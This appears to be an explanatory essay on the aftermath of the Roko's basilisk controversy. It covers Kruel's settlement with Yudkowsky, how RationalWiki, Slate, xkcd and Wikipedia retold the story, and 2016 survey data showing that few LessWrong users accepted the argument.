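Kruel tried to end the quarrel in *Breaking the vicious cycle*, which he posted on LessWrong by 23 November 2014, within two days of the xkcd comic about the basilisk. He wrote that he did not enjoy the controversy and that it was turning into a flame war. He admitted that his posts very likely contained misrepresentations, because he had written most of them in a hurry, but said he had never deliberately lied or misrepresented anyone. He offered to publish replies approved by MIRI, "of any length and content", above anything on his blog.

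The offer would have left MIRI with the work of reading the posts and writing the replies. Several commenters thought an official response would only give Kruel's blog more standing. Others noticed that the post contained no apology and asked why he didn't write the corrections himself.

Luke Muehlhauser, MIRI's executive director, was also unsure about adding counterclaims. He described Kruel's criticisms as a mix of "kinda fair" points, deliberate straw men and largely irrelevant character assassination. His example of a straw man was the claim that the intelligence explosion hypothesis is a tautology. He mostly wished Kruel were more consistently constructive, as he thought many of MIRI's other critics were.

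Kruel then deleted the quotations page and a post about Yudkowsky's personality. He apologised for both as needlessly offensive, and said that if he could start again he would probably stay silent about MIRI and LessWrong. At another user's request, he removed "Putting words into SIAI's mouth" and retitled a post that accused the institute of brainwashing people. He also deleted "Why you should be wary of the Singularity Institute". In a notice on the retitled post, he expressed regret for "the venom and the personal attacks" but did not automatically repudiate his arguments. He was less sure about deleting his page on the basilisk. He wrote that people might then conclude he took the basilisk seriously and begin to take it more seriously themselves.

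Yudkowsky offered him two ways out:

- **A public retraction.** Kruel would put a header on all his blog posts saying that he regretted them, that Yudkowsky was decent and honest, and that one-sided quotation can make anybody look terrible. Yudkowsky would then deal with him as if starting from scratch.
- **Complete withdrawal.** Kruel would delete his site, leave all related discussions and never mention MIRI or Yudkowsky again. Yudkowsky would then never mention him, and would urge others to do the same.

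If Kruel did neither, Yudkowsky would feel free to tell people that Kruel had carried on "a one-sided vendetta" and searched the internet for sentences to take out of context for his "hateblog". One commenter compared the demand for a header on every page to a Stalinist self-criticism. Another, who had found some of Kruel's writing useful for thinking about how MIRI could improve, said that LessWrong needed both critics and basic kindness, and that the only reply needed was "Good".

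Kruel accepted parts of both proposals. He wouldn't delete his homepage, which dated from 2001 and was mostly about other things, and pointed out that the header would look strange above his photographs and mathematics posts. He promised to add nothing negative to future discussions, though he still planned to share links to MIRI's work and to professional critiques of it. He deleted many more posts, removed the names of Yudkowsky, MIRI and LessWrong from others, and put a slightly altered version of Yudkowsky's text on his "about" page. It called Yudkowsky decent and honest, and expressed regret for the posts Kruel had deleted.

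Yudkowsky said he had no time to evaluate the changes. He accepted them as a possible sign of good faith and promised not to speak ill of Kruel unless he got evidence that something had gone wrong. He was satisfied with a header on only the relevant posts, but strongly advised Kruel not to discuss these subjects online at all. Kruel thanked him, asked him to report any further problems privately, and said he was logging out.

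One commenter objected that the edited posts now seemed to criticise "AI risk advocates" instead of Yudkowsky, MIRI or LessWrong, and called this "more insidiously disingenuous". Kruel replied that he had deleted anything offensive and kept only general posts about AI risk, many of which had never named MIRI. The commenter had a point, because readers can't easily check a charge against an unnamed group. But Yudkowsky himself had proposed that Kruel stop mentioning him and MIRI, which meant removing their names.

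The settlement dealt with Kruel's conduct but did not resolve the disagreement about AI. In the November thread he still called the idea of an intelligence explosion within minutes an extraordinary claim, and one commenter doubted that he had changed his mind on any factual point.

Kruel now writes *Axis of Ordinary*, a free newsletter made up mostly of links to AI research and news. He had published 1,312 issues by May 2026, according to the newsletter directory Reletter. One issue that month led with the mathematician Timothy Gowers's trial of GPT-5.5 Pro and his warning that mathematics would soon face a crisis if AI kept improving at its current rate. Kruel evidently follows the field closely, but the links don't show whether he still holds the views on AI risk he defended in 2012.

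## What did the affair do to LessWrong's reputation?

For about five years, people who wanted to know what Yudkowsky had deleted had to look outside LessWrong. Many found RationalWiki, and by the end of 2014 the story had also appeared in a national magazine and a popular webcomic.

### RationalWiki and Slate

A few months after the deletion, an anonymous editor added a paragraph about it to RationalWiki's article on LessWrong. The editor didn't describe Roko's argument, and may not have known it. The editor wrote that there was an idea so horrible that knowing about it made it more likely to come true, and that Yudkowsky kept everyone safe by deleting it, then added, "Yes they really do believe that." *Roko's basilisk*, on LessWrong's wiki, quotes the passage and explains that the editor had inferred this from Yudkowsky's comments. His furious reply made that inference easy to draw, but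 it showed only how one moderator had reacted.

RationalWiki's editors later gave the basilisk its own article. In 2015 the article opened by calling the basilisk a futurist version of Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because so much is at stake if he exists. It described Roko's idea as "an argument used" to persuade people to accept certain beliefs about AI, or even to donate. In *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko’s basilisk*, Bensinger objected that nobody ever cited an example of someone using it that way.

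Bensinger explained that a reader who accepts Roko's warning about CEV could decide to donate more or conclude, as Roko did, that nobody should build such an AI. Many people who retold the story wrongly attributed the first conclusion to Roko, which turned his objection to Yudkowsky's plan into an attempt to extort money for it. Bensinger found similar misreadings in Outer Places and Business Insider, whose writer joked that people had better help the robots or the robots would kill them.

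By 2021 RationalWiki's article was more careful. It acknowledged that Roko had partly wanted to point out a flaw in CEV, and that neither Yudkowsky nor LessWrong endorsed the basilisk. The editors still accused the community of endorsing almost all of the basilisk's premises. That is largely true, but Yudkowsky rejected the ones that make the threat work, including the idea that a rational agent would give in to it.

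People were already repeating the wiki's wording before the press took much interest. In June 2014, a post on the community site MetaFilter, *posting such things on an Internet forum could cause incalculable harm*, reproduced the wiki's statements about readers in serious distress and about LessWrong users trying to erase evidence of themselves so that a future AI couldn't copy them. A month later, Slate published David Auerbach's "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time".

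Auerbach correctly wrote that Yudkowsky suppressed the topic because he thought the idea was dangerous, not because he expected the basilisk to exist. He also argued that people who committed themselves to TDT made the blackmail more likely because the AI would see that it worked on them, but this is true only of people who would give in. He then asserted that at least some LessWrong members believed everything the basilisk required, and quoted a friend's quip that believing in it might be a "referendum on autism". Bensinger complained that Auerbach never addressed how many believers there were.

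Slate also helped spread the claim that readers had been driven towards breakdowns. Auerbach wrote that, according to Yudkowsky, Roko had given several users nightmares and brought them to the point of breakdown. Roko had mentioned only one person at SIAI with nightmares, who must have had them before he published the post. The New York Observer had printed a rumour that one reader had a nervous breakdown. By October 2021, Wikipedia's article on LessWrong attributed to Yudkowsky the claim that the idea had caused "nervous breakdowns" among readers. A former Wikipedia administrator protested on LessWrong that none of the three cited sources supported this, and traced the claim back to Roko's remark.

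That explanation leaves out Yudkowsky's deletion notice, which reported harm to some readers. The journalists didn't invent the harm, but they made it sound worse than the notice did. People still repeat the claim. *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference*, an attack on people who fear superintelligence, quotes Auerbach's sentence about breakdowns.

### xkcd and the 2015 correction

An xkcd comic from November 2014 showed a superintelligent AI that wanted to stay in its box. The basilisk appeared only in the hidden caption, which assumed that there were "Roko's Basilisk people" and joked about building an AI to torment everyone who failed to make fun of them.

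In *xkcd on the AI box experiment*, LessWrong users worried about what newcomers would find. One searched Google for the basilisk and got RationalWiki's article first, with nothing on the first page from Yudkowsky or anyone else at LessWrong. On Reddit's xkcd forum, Yudkowsky had meanwhile posted a long attack on RationalWiki, which the comic hadn't mentioned. The moderators removed it, told him not to bring his "personal vendetta" there, and later restored an edited version.

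Even Yudkowsky's admirers thought he had handled the matter badly. The user thakil drafted a cheerful alternative in which Yudkowsky would admit that he had overreacted, say that everyone has bad days on the internet, and invite people to read his better work. Someone else proposed selling plush basilisks to raise money for MIRI. Another user defended Yudkowsky's bluntness, arguing that sometimes a person has to state the facts and tell others they are wrong. One reader, who had idealised Yudkowsky to an unhealthy degree, was grateful for the affair because it had shown that he was human.

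The most practical suggestion was a calm, factual article on LessWrong's own wiki. The user who suggested it hadn't written one for fear that the two sides would keep deleting each other's work. The wiki didn't get a page on the basilisk until October 2015. Its editors set out Roko's reasoning, quoted Yudkowsky's explanations at length, and wrote that no outside source had yet given any evidence that users took the basilisk seriously, except the moderators' behaviour.

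When Bensinger announced the page, he said the ban was over and put much of the blame for the "mythology" on LessWrong's own moderation. This made the correction more credible than a simple attack on RationalWiki would have been, but it came more than a year after Slate's article.

### Did LessWrong's users believe the argument?

There was some evidence that people believed in the basilisk, though the wiki editors were right that most accounts offered little. Some readers had reported distress in 2010, and Roko returned a few months after the deletion and wrote that he wished he had "never learned about any of these ideas". He put the probability of harm at about 1 in 500, which is far from certainty but high enough to frighten someone who thinks the harm would be torture. RationalWiki's editors also quote Michael Anissimov, MIRI's former advocacy director, who said in 2013 that people were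 "being foolish by not taking the basilisk idea seriously".

However, most commenters on Roko's post had rejected his argument, and gwern reported that only a few LessWrong users seemed to take it very seriously. He found it funny that outsiders who knew no such people were so sure who was affected. Gwern knew the forum well, but his report was one user's impression.

Better evidence came from the 2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey, which was also open to people who had moved from the site to related blogs and communities. It drew 3,083 respondents, though many skipped questions. Of the 2,077 who said whether they knew the thought experiment, 73.2 percent did. The survey then asked, "Do you think Roko's argument for the Basilisk is correct?"

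| Answer | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 75 | 5.1% |
| Yes, but its conclusions don't apply for other reasons | 339 | 23.1% |
| No | 1,055 | 71.8% |

The people in the second row had no reason to fear the basilisk, because they thought that the argument's conclusions didn't apply. A hostile reader could still add them to the first row and report that 28 percent believed in it. The 5.1 percent may itself be too high. Eight of the 75 had said earlier that they had heard of the basilisk but didn't know what it was, and leaving them out lowers the figure to 4.6 percent. Surveys also tend to get a few percent of absurd answers to almost any question. The organiser regretted not asking whether Barack Obama was a hippopotamus, which would have shown how many people were joking.

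Some believers may have avoided the questions. Eight people skipped the first question about the basilisk but answered the one right after that section. If all eight were believers, the share of believers would rise only to 5.6 percent. The organiser acknowledged that others might have lied or abandoned the survey, but thought this unlikely to change the result much.

Only about half of the 75, roughly 36 people, considered such thought experiments dangerous for reasons of decision theory, the danger Roko had described. They were 2.5 percent of those who answered the question about his argument. Among all respondents, the most popular reason for calling these thought experiments dangerous was that they "make everybody involved look foolish", which 253 people chose.

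More respondents reported anxiety about the basilisk than belief in it. About 21 percent said they had felt some anxiety, though more than half of these said it was only because they worried about everything. RationalWiki's editors cite these figures as a sign of "non-negligible ongoing concern", while warning that the respondents had selected themselves. But the question covered anxiety at any time, so the answers can't show that the concern was ongoing. When asked whether they were worrying about it at that moment, 5.5 percent said yes, again mostly people who worried about everything.

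The survey also asked respondents the longest they had spent worrying. Of the 804 people who gave some length of time, 711, or 88 percent, chose an hour or less. The organiser's figure of 93.8 percent mistakenly includes people who had never worried. The other 93 had worried for a day or longer, including four who had worried for years. These answers seem inconsistent with the earlier question, where only 331 people reported any anxiety, so the exact numbers may be unreliable.

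The results are also relevant to the suspicion that MIRI profited from fear. People who said the argument was correct were about twice as likely as others to donate to MIRI, but they gave $6,601 in all, about 5 percent of the reported total and no more than their share of respondents. The survey can't show what people believed in 2010, and some of the most frightened may have left by 2016. Still, the results make it very unlikely that the community as a whole ever accepted the basilisk, though a few people did and a larger number had worried about it briefly.

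### Who did the damage?

Nobody has measured how much the affair hurt LessWrong's reputation, but users noticed damage while the ban was still in force. One looked through Reddit threads that linked to the site and found people bringing up the basilisk far more often than expected, usually to mock it. The user thought this had probably made LessWrong less useful to MIRI for finding talented people. Others observed that the basilisk worked better as an insult than the old jokes about cryonics, freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them. In write-in answers quoted with the *2016 LessWrong Diaspora Survey Analysis*, one person called the basilisk silly and mildly off-putting, though not enough to outweigh the site's value. Another complained that the ridicule had stopped people from thinking about more plausible ideas involving acausal trade.

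The ban did the most harm, because it made the story interesting and stopped the people who could have corrected it from doing so on their own forum. RationalWiki's editors added the misreading of Roko's purpose and the early claim that everyone believed him. In the 2016 survey, 19.6 percent of those who said where they had read the argument named RationalWiki, almost as many as the 20.2 percent who named Roko's post. Only 4.4 percent named a news article and 3.8 percent xkcd, though the survey reached few of the outsiders who would have found the story there. One user thought Yudkowsky had no right to complain about RationalWiki after forcing people to rely on it. Another replied that helping to cause a mistake doesn't take away someone's right to object to it. The second user was right, but Yudkowsky would have had a stronger case if he had published his own account earlier.

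Instead, he kept giving people new reasons to talk about the affair. When he finally discussed the basilisk in the uncensored Reddit thread, he tried to give it an obscene new name and, according to RationalWiki's editors, dismissed other people's arguments without explaining why. After Slate's article appeared, he banned several people from LessWrong's Facebook group without warning, including some who had taken part in threads about the article. In November he said he had been removing everyone who made stupid comments, not only people who mocked the basilisk. That may be true, but the timing made the bans look like more censorship.

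Kruel's part in spreading the basilisk story seems smaller. He told LessWrong users in November 2014 that he had sometimes tried to correct specific problems on RationalWiki, but had trouble finding time to check every sentence and phrase his changes so that other editors wouldn't undo them. That same month he defended the wiki against one of Yudkowsky's accusations. Its editors had written that under TDT, punishing a copy of someone counts as punishing that person. Yudkowsky called this either malicious or wilfully ignorant, because TDT is neutral on personal identity. Kruel called the accusation of malice "a huge exaggeration" and quoted LessWrong's wiki and Roko to show how the editors could have got the idea. Yudkowsky was right about the theory, though the editors had probably made an honest mistake, as Kruel argued. But another user looked up the passage from Roko and found that the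 next lines didn't support Kruel's reading, and a second user criticised him for quoting selectively.

Kruel's page of Yudkowsky quotations did harm that had nothing to do with the basilisk. After he deleted it, a doctoral student described being advised not to cite Yudkowsky in a thesis, mainly because people who searched for Yudkowsky's name found "crazy quotes". The student had spent a month or two finding ways to use the ideas without crediting him. This is only one person's account, and the advisers could have judged the ideas on their merits, but it is the most specific account of harm that anyone gave in the discussion. Another commenter told Kruel that he overestimated his influence and had mostly wasted people's time.

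### How people tell the story now

The basilisk became celebrity news in 2018. The singer Grimes had put a character called "Rococo Basilisk" in a 2015 music video, and Elon Musk contacted her after thinking of the same pun. Vice and Live Science explained the thought experiment as the joke that had brought the couple together. In *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020), a blogger described the basilisk as "basically a meme used to mock LW, or tech geeks more broadly", but thought it was unclear how seriously LessWrong had ever taken it.

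By March 2026, Wikipedia's *Roko's basilisk* included gwern's remark about how few believers there were, and its introduction noted that people had since dismissed the reports of panicked users as exaggerated or inconsequential. This version is much closer to the evidence than the 2014 accounts, but it still doesn't mention that Roko was arguing against building the AI he described, so readers can easily come away with the old misunderstanding.

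The Wikipedia article also covers the Zizians, a small group that broke away from the rationalist community around LessWrong and that investigators have linked to several killings. Its source for this is Christopher Beam's July 2025 report in The New York Times, "She Wanted to Save the World From A.I. Then the Killings Started". Its editors write that the basilisk heavily influenced the group's philosophy and that the group's leader, Ziz LaSota, believes the basilisk is real. They quote LaSota's blog, where LaSota described coming to believe that "a coalition of all unfriendly A.I.s" would torture LaSota for continuing to try to save the world.

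This is almost the reverse of Roko's scenario, in which a friendly AI punishes people for doing too little to save the world. Both involve fear of future punishment by an AI, but the quotation doesn't show that LaSota accepted Roko's argument or that this fear led to any violence. Anna Salamon, the director of the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation with close ties to LessWrong, discussed the group in terms of a much more common belief, that AI will either bring utopia or kill everybody. She considers that idea already "a chunk of the way toward doomsday cult dynamics".
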